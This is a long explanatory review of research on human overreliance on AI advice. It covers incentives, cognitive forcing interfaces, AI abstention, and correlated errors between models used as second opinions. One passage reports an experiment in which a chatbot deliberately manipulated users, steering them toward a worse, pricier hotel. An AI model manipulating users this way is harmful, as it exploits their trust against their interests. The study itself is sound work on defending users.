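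In this small-scale example of the transfer problem, the students failed to apply a lesson about one function of a machine to another function of the same machine on the same day. Practice with failures may suit a tool that goes wrong in two or three known ways. But a chatbot can invent a reference, make a calculation error, miss an exception to a rule or misread the question, and no course could give students practice with every kind of error.

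The analysis included only 23 students, and the 18 percent in the practiced group was two people. According to records of what the students looked at, those who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89 percent of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49 percent among those who followed it. But one in five of those who followed it had just looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong, so a reminder to check would not have helped them.

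Two years later, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Complacency, meaning too little monitoring of a machine, arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and simple practice does not overcome it.

That conclusion seems to contradict Manzey's own experiments, in which practice clearly reduced some errors. Skitka's short lesson on errors also reduced some. The conclusion fits these results if "prevented" means "eliminated", since neither kind of training stopped the errors altogether. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that training is useless. The point about attention is harder to dispute, because telling people to watch the gauges doesn't increase how much they can watch at once.

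### Paying people to admit ignorance

Perhaps people know that AI makes mistakes but don't care enough to look for them. Financial incentives are the obvious way to test this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Most research on overreliance measures only whether people end up right or wrong, but participants in these experiments could also decline to answer.

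Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in an Italian animated film and the hairstyle of a character in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that a language model would tend to make up answers. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, compared with 6 percent for people who could choose to consult it. The live model had failed to respond to about one request in ten, so the second experiment used stored wrong answers instead. In that experiment, people without AI declined 44 percent of the questions, compared with 3 percent for those who could consult it.

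The other three experiments added a financial incentive for some participants, who earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". The researchers explained this rule once in the third experiment and repeated it with every question in the fourth. The fifth was like the fourth, except that the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI answers do at the top of many search results.

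| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The percentages are shares of all six questions. With AI and no payment, people answered nearly everything but got far fewer answers right than people without AI, so the AI must have replaced some answers that they would have got right on their own. Only the third of these three experiments asked about confidence. There, AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 without payment, and from 38 to 74 with payment.

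Financial incentives helped a little. They restored about a fifth of the lost "I don't know" answers in the fourth and fifth experiments and hardly any in the third. They recovered about a third of the lost accuracy in all three. When people could choose whether to ask the AI, those with money at stake asked less often. In the fourth experiment, they asked on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those without money at stake.

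Under the payment rule in the fourth experiment, the average paid participant with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for the average paid participant without AI. Participants could have avoided a loss by typing "I don't know" for every question.

Payment raised the rate at which people declined by a similar number of percentage points with and without AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money. They conclude that people can still use their own judgment when they have a reason to, but that small incentives don't remove the pull of a ready answer. The penalty was only 10 cents, so it is unknown whether larger incentives would work better.

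They also argue, less convincingly, that people's deference can't have been sensible delegation, since the advice was usually wrong. But the participants had little reason to suspect that the advice was bad. When the researchers put the same questions to stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the models often answered correctly, except on the hardest question. Someone used to such models might reasonably ask the AI about a turtle. The participants' confidence of 76 in answers that were right one time in ten is still hard to defend.

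As in the Paris experiment, the design can't separate better judgment from greater distrust, because nearly all the advice was wrong.

### Money with feedback

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants short puzzles, most of which tempt people into a quick wrong answer, and let them consult a chatbot on each one. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some puzzles and confidently wrong on others. Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt the chatbot's answers with little scrutiny.

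In the first of three experiments described in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026), people without the chatbot solved about 46 percent of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71 percent when the chatbot was right and 31 percent when it was wrong. Those who opened the chat followed more than 90 percent of the correct advice and about 80 percent of the incorrect advice.

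The third experiment tested a remedy on 450 people. One group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether their answer was right. The other group got no bonuses or feedback. The last two rows of the first block below are approximate because they come from applying signal detection theory to the averages.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
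|---|---|---|
| **When people opened the chat** | | |
| Wrong advice rejected | 20% | 42% |
| Right advice rejected | 12% | 8% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Threshold (c) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| **Puzzles solved** | | |
| Without AI | 42% | 64% |
| AI available and right | 69% | 81% |
| AI available and wrong | 31% | 46% |

People rejected twice as much wrong advice and less of the right advice. A general increase in distrust can't explain this, because it would have led people to reject more right advice too. They became much better at telling right advice from wrong, while their threshold for accepting advice changed only a little. This is among the most encouraging results for efforts to make users more vigilant.

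Participants received pay and feedback together, though, so we can't tell which produced the gains. The smaller gains in Marcoccia and colleagues' study suggest that money alone may not be enough, but the tasks also differed. People who try harder can solve a logic puzzle and so discover that the chatbot is wrong, but they can't work out the color of a cartoon turtle. Camerer and Hogarth had already found that the effect of incentives in general depends on whether effort helps with the task.

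Immediate feedback is also rare outside a laboratory. A system that could tell users at once whether each answer was right could give them the right answer instead. An employer could still have staff practice on old cases with known outcomes, with some wrong AI advice mixed in. The experiment did not test whether the improvement would last after the feedback stopped.

Even these more discriminating users would do worse with a very accurate AI than someone who accepted all its answers. Suppose they kept the same rejection rates with an AI that is right on 90 of 100 questions with two possible answers. They would get about 87 right, compared with 81 for users without pay and feedback and 90 for someone who accepted everything. They would do better than accepting everything only if the AI were wrong more than about 16 percent of the time.

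The lower half of the table shows no sign that pay and feedback reduced the damage done by wrong AI answers. Without pay and feedback, people solved 12 percentage points fewer puzzles when the AI was wrong than when they had no AI. The gap was 19 points with pay and feedback, even though everyone had improved. This apparent increase may not be real, because the figures without AI come from a single puzzle per person.

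People at work face time pressure more often than they get a bonus for every answer. In the second experiment, with 485 people, some participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle. Those who opened the chat followed wrong advice in 72 percent of cases, about as often as people with unlimited time (75 percent). But when the AI was wrong, regular users of the chat solved only 12 percent of the puzzles under time pressure, compared with 20 percent without it. Users can quickly reject an answer they suspect is wrong, but they need time to find a better one.

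Some people seem to need less help than others to avoid overreliance. In the first experiment, wrong advice was less likely to mislead participants with a high need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. It was more likely to mislead those who trusted AI more. In the second experiment, trust again predicted who followed the AI's advice, but need for cognition did not clearly do so.

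Shaw told Dolan that surrendering to an AI is not always irrational, since it can make people faster and more accurate. When people want to keep their own skills, he recommended that they form an answer first and then use the AI to challenge it. This is good advice, but users have to remember it each time.

### Having to answer for the result

Employers seldom pay people for each correct answer and more often hold them accountable, which has had mixed results with automated aids too. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that people follow fewer wrong recommendations when they are accountable for accuracy.

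Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which automated systems made errors, and varied whether the pilots would have to account for their performance. This made no significant difference. When the researchers reanalysed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable had done better, whatever the experimenters had told them.

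One possible explanation is that pilots already answer to airlines, regulators and passengers, so being held accountable by an experimenter adds little. If so, extra accountability may help casual chatbot users more than doctors or lawyers, whose mistakes already have consequences. The lawyers who filed six invented precedents were accountable to a judge but still did not look up the cases.

The link between feeling accountable and performing well may not be causal. Careful pilots may check their instruments more and also be more willing to say that they feel responsible. In that case, an airline could select careful pilots, but telling the others that someone will review their decisions would not make them more careful.

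## Interfaces that make users think before accepting an answer

Shaw advised people to form their own answer before consulting the AI. They can forget to do this, but an interface can require it by hiding the AI's answer until the user has typed their own. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which designers of AI tools borrowed from medicine.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) explain in *To Trust or to Think* why users might need an interface that makes them think before accepting an answer. Reading the AI's explanation of every answer takes effort, so people tend to form a general opinion of the AI and follow or ignore it on that basis, rather than checking each explanation for faulty reasoning as developers had hoped. Explanations can even increase overreliance, because people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent.

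### How each design should work

| Design | What the user has to do | Why it should help |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer first** | Give an answer, then see the AI's and decide whether to change | The AI's answer can't influence the first one, and a disagreement makes the user curious |
| **Wait** | Wait, perhaps for 30 seconds, until the AI's answer appears | The user starts on the problem and has a guess to compare with the AI's answer |
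| **Advice on request** | Click a button to see the AI's answer | People may read advice more carefully when they have asked for it |
| **Partial explanation** | Fill in the missing part of the AI's reasoning | The user can't follow the reasoning without doing some of it |
| **Naming assumptions** | Say what the AI took for granted at some step of its plan | The user examines the basis of the answer as well as the polished result |

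Earlier experiments had given some support to the first two designs. People made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation after deciding alone, and just delaying the recommendation could also help. Having users answer first suits a diagnosis or a forecast, but it makes less sense for a report, since they probably asked the AI so that they wouldn't have to write one.

The case for advice on request is weaker. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) traces the idea to reactance, the tendency to resist unrequested advice. But reactance leads people to reject advice, so a design that avoids it should mainly reduce underreliance. It can reduce overreliance only if people read the advice more critically or choose not to ask for it, and most people ask. In Marcoccia and colleagues' film quizzes, people did only slightly better when the AI's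 wrong answers were shown only on request than in a separate experiment where they appeared automatically. In both experiments they did far worse than people without AI, so having to ask gave little protection.

The first three designs give users a chance to think but don't prompt them to consider why the AI might be wrong, although Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe the 2021 experiment as if it had. The missing prompt may matter because the older procedures that worked usually gave people something new to consider.

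### The first experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the first three designs on 199 American adults recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor.

A simulated AI suggested answers and was right 75 percent of the time. Every time it was wrong, it had failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrates in the photograph and suggested replacing something else. Because it also listed the ingredients it had recognized, a user could catch the error by comparing the list with the photograph.

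Some people worked without AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was unsure. The rest saw these only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table gives the results for the first choice, the main source of carbohydrates.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
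| Agreed with the AI's error | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, making people think before accepting its answer undid a little less than half of the damage, and they still did much worse than they would have done alone. Across all meals, the two groups with AI barely differed, and both got fewer right than the AI did.

The three forcing designs gave similar results, so the experiment can't show which is best. The benefit was also smaller on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, 18 percent of people without AI got both choices right, compared with 3 percent of those given ordinary explanations and 9 percent with forcing. Agreement with both parts of the AI's wrong answer fell only from 30 to 26 percent with forcing, a difference that could be due to chance.

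### How often the AI has to be wrong

If forcing helps when the AI is wrong but hardly changes the total, it must do some harm when the AI is right. The estimate of that harm below is approximate because it uses published averages that were adjusted for who used which design.

The AI was wrong on three of every 12 scored meals. People with ordinary explanations were right on 8 percent of those meals and 56 percent of all meals, so they must have been right on (56 − 0.25 × 8) ÷ 0.75 = 72 percent of the meals where the AI was right. People with forcing interfaces were right on 27 percent of the meals where the AI was wrong and 57 percent of all meals, so their figure is (57 − 0.25 × 27) ÷ 0.75 = 67 percent.

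Forcing therefore gained 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lost 5 when it was right. If *e* is the share of answers that are wrong, forcing every decision raises accuracy only when

19*e* > 5(1 − *e*), or *e* > 5/24, which is about 21 percent.

Because the published figures are rounded, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 16 to 25 percent. Chance adds more uncertainty, since the groups did not differ significantly across all meals. The true loss on right answers might be more than five points, or zero.

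By the same figures, people who used forcing interfaces rejected about 52 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 36 percent for people given ordinary explanations, but they also rejected more of the right advice, about 33 percent compared with 28. They were better at telling right advice from wrong and also more inclined to reject advice in general. In signal detection terms, forcing raised discrimination from about 0.2 to 0.5 and lowered the threshold for rejection from about 0.5 to 0.2. These numbers are also rough, because some people counted as rejecting the advice had just picked the wrong ingredient. Pay and immediate feedback improved discrimination more in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but it used logic puzzles rather than photographs of meals, so the results can't be compared fairly.

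An AI that is wrong a fifth of the time is poor by current standards. With a more accurate AI, forcing every decision is worthwhile only if mistakes made when the AI is wrong do more harm than mistakes made when it is right. The last column below shows how many times as much harm they must do.

| The AI is wrong in | Change in right answers per 100 decisions | How much more harmful the AI's errors must be |
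|---|---|---|
| 25% of cases | +1.0 | No more harmful |
| 10% of cases | −2.6 | 2.4 times |
| 5% of cases | −3.8 | 5 times |
| 1% of cases | −4.8 | 26 times |

A hospital might accept a ratio of five for drug doses, if following a wrong dose can kill a patient and doubting a right one usually means a phone call to the pharmacy. Few everyday questions have a ratio near 26. The table also leaves out the user's time and assumes that people would gain and lose the same number of points with a better AI. They may gain less, because people who rarely see errors have less reason to look for them.

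Making users think first only in doubtful cases is more promising. Suppose an AI gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. By the figures above, forcing users to think before every decision would correct about 19 of those errors but introduce 45 new ones. If the AI could mark its 200 least certain answers, and these included 60 of its errors, forcing only those decisions would correct about 11 errors and introduce seven. The net gain would be only about four correct answers in 1,000, compared with a net loss of 26 from forcing every decision, and the user would avoid 800 interruptions.

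Buçinca and colleagues similarly recommend reserving forcing for the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. This requires an AI whose confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong. In the example, 40 errors still reach the user without a pause, and users may start to assume that an answer without a pause is safe. That would be an error of omission, like that of the students in the flight simulator who relied on their aid to alert them to every problem.

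### AI systems that decline to advise

An AI could also withhold its most doubtful answers, which would force users to think through those questions on their own. Developers have mostly optimized AI systems to answer every time, even when the answer is unlikely to be right, but researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere have been working on systems that decline to answer when their confidence is low.

The meal experiment gives a rough idea of when declining would help. People without AI found the main carbohydrate source in 49 percent of the meals that the AI got wrong and, by the same calculation as before, in about 40 percent of the others. An AI that could calculate exactly how likely each answer was to be wrong should show the answer immediately when that chance was below about 21 percent. It should force the user to think first when the chance was between 21 and 55 percent, and decline to answer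 when it was above 55 percent. These limits apply only to this task, where people did badly on their own. Declining would help at a lower chance of error if users were more capable, and only at a higher one if people also struggled with the questions that the AI gets wrong.

Users must also tolerate an AI that sometimes gives no advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked people to make personal finance decisions. One group's AI advised on every decision. The other group's AI advised on only some, and the researchers told that group its AI was selective. Neither group learned whether its decisions were right.

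When the AI was selective, people who rated their own financial expertise highly accepted more of the advice they received, while people who rated it low tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of comparing each recommendation with one's own opinion. A selective AI spared confident people some of this effort, but it left less confident people to make difficult decisions without advice. When the AI always gave advice, confident people accepted less of it as the session went on, although it was sound throughout. The selective AI slowed this decline.

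The experiment did not test whether declining prevents overreliance, because the AI declined at random and its advice was always appropriate. If anything, the result for confident users is a reason for caution. A real system would still give some wrong answers confidently, and users who knew that it declined when unsure might accept these more readily than before.

### Later tests of cognitive forcing

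Cognitive forcing has had a mixed record since 2021. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested it with people who received biased AI advice while making decisions about mental health emergencies. Forcing did not reduce the bias, and *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites this result as a warning against assuming that forcing always works.

An earlier experiment on such emergencies suggests why it might fail there. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. For each call, they had to send medical help, or call the police if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as Black or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

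Pausing can help a user notice that the AI has overlooked the rice in a meal, but it doesn't reveal the bias in one of these calls. A recommendation to send the police can look reasonable in any single case, so the bias would show only in a comparison of many calls. Changing the form of the advice worked better in this experiment. People's decisions stayed unbiased when the AI flagged a feature of the case without recommending what to do.

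*AI Watchdog* compared a warning that people could dismiss with one that they had to answer in writing. The 150 participants planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for instance by steering them toward a hotel with a lower rating and a higher price. People who got no warning followed 72 percent of the recommendations. Those who got a warning at the moment of manipulation followed 54 percent. Those who also had to write a response followed 63 percent, which was not clearly different from either of the other groups. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from writing, but people who had to write followed more of the recommendations than those who only got the warning.

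Ghosh and colleagues studied longer tasks. Many AI tools now show the user a plan before carrying out a request, and a mistake in the plan can spoil the work that follows. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews and reorganizing the minutes of a city council meeting. Three plans contained an error that carried over into the draft. One had a flawed step, one lacked an essential step, and one included irrelevant steps.

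After a first look at the plan and draft, one group chose a step and said what the AI must have assumed there. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth clicked a button to proceed. Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work, and the researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the planted errors.

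The group that named assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the group that answered the "what if" question accepted the most. This was the only difference in overreliance between groups that chance could not easily explain, so asking about assumptions worked better than asking "what if", but not clearly better than asking nothing. The assumptions group's lower overreliance did not come with more underreliance, since it also rejected the fewest sound drafts, though that difference could be due to chance.

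Asking both questions brought no measurable benefit. People who answered both reported more mental effort than those who only named assumptions, yet they rated the exercise as more helpful than either single-question group did. As with the SLOW checklist for doctors, users' approval was a poor guide to whether the step worked.

Before Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for the tasks and for participants' traits, the assumptions group was the most accurate of the four. After the adjustment, its odds of judging a draft correctly were less than half those of the group with no questions (an odds ratio of 0.45). The adjusted analysis also reverses the results for the tasks, so that people appear to do better on faulty drafts than on sound ones. The statistical model may have had right and wrong judgments swapped. Asking for assumptions is a promising idea, but it won't be an established remedy until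 someone repeats the experiment.

The team's interviews with 12 people suggest how the question can help. One person had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, this person went back to a step in the plan and realized that the AI seemed to be relying on information nobody had given it.

### Making checks cheaper

De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested partial explanations in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network. In another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. All of them got a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions, but according to *AI Watchdog*, they did so less than full explanations.

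This is the opposite of what we would expect if forcing worked by making people do more of the thinking. It makes more sense under a rival account by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of engaging with a task against those of relying on the AI, so they check the AI's answer only when checking seems worth the effort. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes errors easier to find, but people will ignore it if reading it is as hard as solving the problem.

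Vasconcelos and colleagues accept cognitive forcing as a way to change how much extra effort it takes to check an AI's answer, because users have to do the thinking in any case. Someone who has already worked out an answer can quickly compare it with the AI's. Their account also gives designers the option of letting users skip the check but making it so easy that most people will do it. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes the same aim as changing the effort and benefits of engaging with explanations.

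A chatbot that answers questions about a contract, for example, might show the relevant clause beside each claim. When the AI is right, the clause would confirm its answer, so such a check should also do less harm than a forced pause, which gives the user time to doubt a right answer.

Several results fit this account. In the meal experiment, cognitive forcing reduced agreement with the AI on the choice that people could check against a photograph, but made no clear difference to agreement on the full answer, which also depended on how similar two ingredients taste. In *AI Watchdog*, the warning that required less effort from users worked at least as well as the one that required more. Incentives, which raise the benefit of checking, also helped somewhat in the film and puzzle experiments.

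The effort of checking can't be the whole explanation, though. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine had five other indicators in front of them and good reason to check them. Some of Bahner's engineering students checked all the readings they needed and still followed the wrong diagnosis. People may never weigh the effort of a check if it doesn't occur to them that the machine could be wrong, or if they can't see what the evidence means. Many important answers also have no easy check; a doctor, for example, can't confirm a subtle diagnosis by comparing it with a photograph.

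### Who benefits, and who objects

How much a person gains from a forced step might depend on their need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking. People who score high look for more information and process it more deeply, while low scorers rely more on shortcuts, such as whether a source seems authoritative. Buçinca and colleagues split their participants at the median score and concluded that the forced steps helped the high scorers more.

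The study's figures support this only in part. When the AI was wrong, the share of high scorers who found the main carbohydrate source rose from 8 percent with ordinary explanations to 29 percent with forcing. Among low scorers, it rose nearly as much, from 9 to 26 percent. The gap between the groups appears on the full task, where high scorers improved from 2 to 11 percent and low scorers from 3 to 6 percent. Only the high scorers' gain on the full task was statistically clear, but that is not enough to show that the two gains differed.

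The high scorers also agreed with the AI's errors more often than the low scorers did (77 versus 50 percent with ordinary explanations). The low scorers agreed less because they more often picked a third ingredient that was also wrong, not because they were more vigilant.

Other evidence is mixed. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes research at Beijing Normal University on how 1,000 students used ChatGPT. In that study, a general willingness to think mattered more than the desire to check whether a particular claim was accurate. By contrast, *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) found no significant difference in accuracy or mental load between people with high and low need for cognition. Shaw and Nave's results on this trait were also mixed.

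The least motivated users may not appear in these results. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. This is a normal precaution in online research, but an employer can't exclude inattentive staff from its figures.

A forced step also has to be tolerable, or people will avoid the tool. Buçinca and colleagues warn that users like the most effective designs least. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* repeats the finding, but the dislike was milder than that suggests. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated their wish to use the system frequently at 3.78 on average with ordinary explanations and 3.62 with forcing, and their trust at 3.91 and 3.72. Neither difference was statistically significant. People did find the forcing designs more complex but not more mentally demanding.

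The trade-off is clearer in correlations. People who did well when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like the system less. But someone who catches an AI making mistakes has a good reason to trust it less, so the correlation may be weak evidence about the interface.

High scorers on need for cognition rated forcing lower for both trust and preference, while low scorers were indifferent. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest stricter steps for people who get less enjoyment from thinking, since they may need the steps more and mind them less. Others have begun to design AI support that adapts to the user. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes need for cognition as especially relevant for this, partly because people with more of it also benefit more from explanations without a recommendation. To adapt this way, a tool would have to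 learn something about each user's personality, and some employees might resent that more than a 30-second wait.

### Getting used to the extra step

The main danger of a forced step is habituation, in which people get so used to the step that they complete it without thinking. They can type anything when they must answer before seeing the AI's answer, or read email during a required wait.

There is very little evidence on how soon this happens. De Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly tested forcing within single sessions. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes. The writing experiment took about an hour, and people still answered questions about more steps of the plan than they had to. But they had only five tasks and knew they could earn a bonus for good feedback.

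Experience with medical software is less encouraging. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles that people give language models in decision-making, cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. Wolczynski and colleagues describe two field studies. In one, frequent recommendations from clinical software tired doctors, who then accepted far fewer of them. In the other, radiologists in two of three hospital departments stopped using the AI's findings because reconciling them with their own was too burdensome.

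These doctors started to ignore the machine, even when it was right, rather than trusting it too much. An organization that adds a forced step to every decision could therefore find that some people click through the step and accept everything, while others give up on the tool.

Making users stop and think only in doubtful cases should slow habituation, because a rare interruption is harder to ignore than a constant one. Nobody seems to have tested this over months of real work. An organization could test it by occasionally inserting a known error into the doubtful cases and recording how many people catch it in the first week and in the thirtieth.

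## Second opinions from people and from other AI systems

If an AI system marks its doubtful answers, users know which ones to check carefully, but the marks don't help when the system is confidently wrong. A second opinion from another person or AI system can reveal such errors even when the user suspects nothing, because if the two answers conflict, at least one must be wrong. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes an automatic version, in which a second model measures how improbable the wording of the first model's answer is. A very improbable answer is likely to be wrong, even if the first model was certain.

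### What a disagreement reveals

The value of a second opinion depends on how often the two advisors make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI and a checker, who may be a person or another AI, each get 10 percent of yes-or-no questions wrong. Let r be the correlation between their errors. If r is 0, the checker is no more likely to be wrong on questions the AI gets wrong than on any others. If r is 1, they are always wrong together. The chance that both are wrong on a question is

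0.1 × 0.1 + r × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09r.

With only two possible answers, advisors who are both wrong give the same answer, so the user sees them agree. Over 1,000 questions, the results would be:

| | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 855 | 882 |
| Only the AI wrong | 90 | 45 | 18 |
| Only the checker wrong | 90 | 45 | 18 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 55 | 82 |
| Share of the AI's errors that a disagreement exposes | 90% | 45% | 18% |
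| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.0% | 8.5% |

Agreement between two sources is good evidence when their errors are independent, since it cuts the risk of a wrong answer from 10 percent to about 1 percent. When their errors have a correlation of 0.8, agreement provides very little evidence, though users may still find it reassuring.

In every column, the AI is right in half of the disagreements, so a user who settled them by tossing a coin would get 90 percent of answers right, the same as someone who accepted everything the AI said. The second opinion still makes it much easier to do better than that. Without it, a user has to be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. Among the disagreements, the user only has to be slightly more likely to reject a wrong answer than a right one. Someone who settled two-thirds of the disagreements correctly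 would get 93 percent of all answers right if the errors were independent, and 91.5 percent if their correlation were 0.5.

This advantage shrinks when the checker is less accurate than the AI. Suppose the AI is wrong on 1 percent of questions, a person is wrong on 10 percent, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 questions, they will disagree on 108, and the AI will be right on 99 of those. The person catches nine of the AI's ten errors but raises eleven false alarms for each one caught. So as AI systems improve, a human second opinion can still expose most of their errors and yet become very hard to use.

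### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

Another AI system is the cheapest source of a second opinion, but the leading systems share many of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two replies to each of 400 prompts. The models, from three different companies, were right 92 percent of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. When one model was wrong, another was also wrong 64 percent of the time, 7.7 times as often as if their errors were independent, so a second model would have exposed only 36 percent of the errors. On 300 harder comparisons about safety, the correlation was 0.60.

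Choosing a checker from a different company made little difference. In a larger group of six leading models, the correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between models from the same company. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a similar pattern among 15 models on two sets of questions, where the average correlations were 0.46 and 0.38. Pairs from different companies were only slightly less correlated than pairs from the same company.

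More accurate models may be worse at checking each other's answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Nobody has fully explained this, but models may learn from much of the same text, and some questions are hard for all of them. Hossain and colleagues found that this shared difficulty accounted for only part of the correlation.

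A less capable model tends to fail on different questions from a leading one, but it fails more often. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, the correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small, freely available ones was only 0.07. The small models were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the six leading ones. By the same kind of calculation, a small model would expose about 57 percent of a leading model's errors, but the leading model would be right in about four out of five disagreements.

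A second opinion is more likely to reveal an error when a question has more than two possible answers, because two advisors can both be wrong and still disagree. But models often choose the same wrong answer. On one set of four-option questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with one-third by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

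Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote didn't always select that answer. On a set of 330 math problems, Chen found 17 that all 67 models got wrong, so no method of choosing among their answers could have produced a correct one.

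Asking the same model again is an even weaker check. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1, an older model, on graduate-level science questions. At least 80 percent of the answers agreed on 77 percent of the questions, but the most common answer was wrong on 48 percent of those questions. A user who presses "regenerate" and gets the same reply has therefore learned little about whether it is right.

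### People fail on different questions

People seem less likely than other AI systems to share an AI's mistakes, which makes them better checkers in this respect. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared paid raters with two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, on tasks such as recognizing deceptive replies and unsafe plans. The correlation was 0.60 between the two models' errors and 0.41 between a model's errors and those of a panel of three people. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which tested the detection of synthetic legal evidence, found a wider gap, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 among four models and 0.26 to 0.34 between the models and people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

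When two opinions differ, someone still has to decide which to trust. In Shi and colleagues' study, the panels were right on 62.5 percent of the items and Sonnet on 65.3 percent. Choosing the correct answer whenever either source had it would have raised accuracy to 78 percent. The researchers tested automatic ways of choosing between the two answers across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human-model pairings. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, chosen in hindsight, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources.

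The human advantage also depends on people answering before they see the AI's answers. Panels working alone were right on 36.7 percent of the items that Sonnet got wrong, while panels whose members saw a list of possible answers from Sonnet were right on only 20.6 percent. This was not a randomized comparison, so the list may not explain the whole difference, but the result is consistent with what we know about automation bias. Sometimes the list included the correct answer, but Sonnet had ranked another answer higher. People seldom picked the correct answer in these cases, even though the list was in random order, and on one set of tasks they did so only 11 percent of the time.

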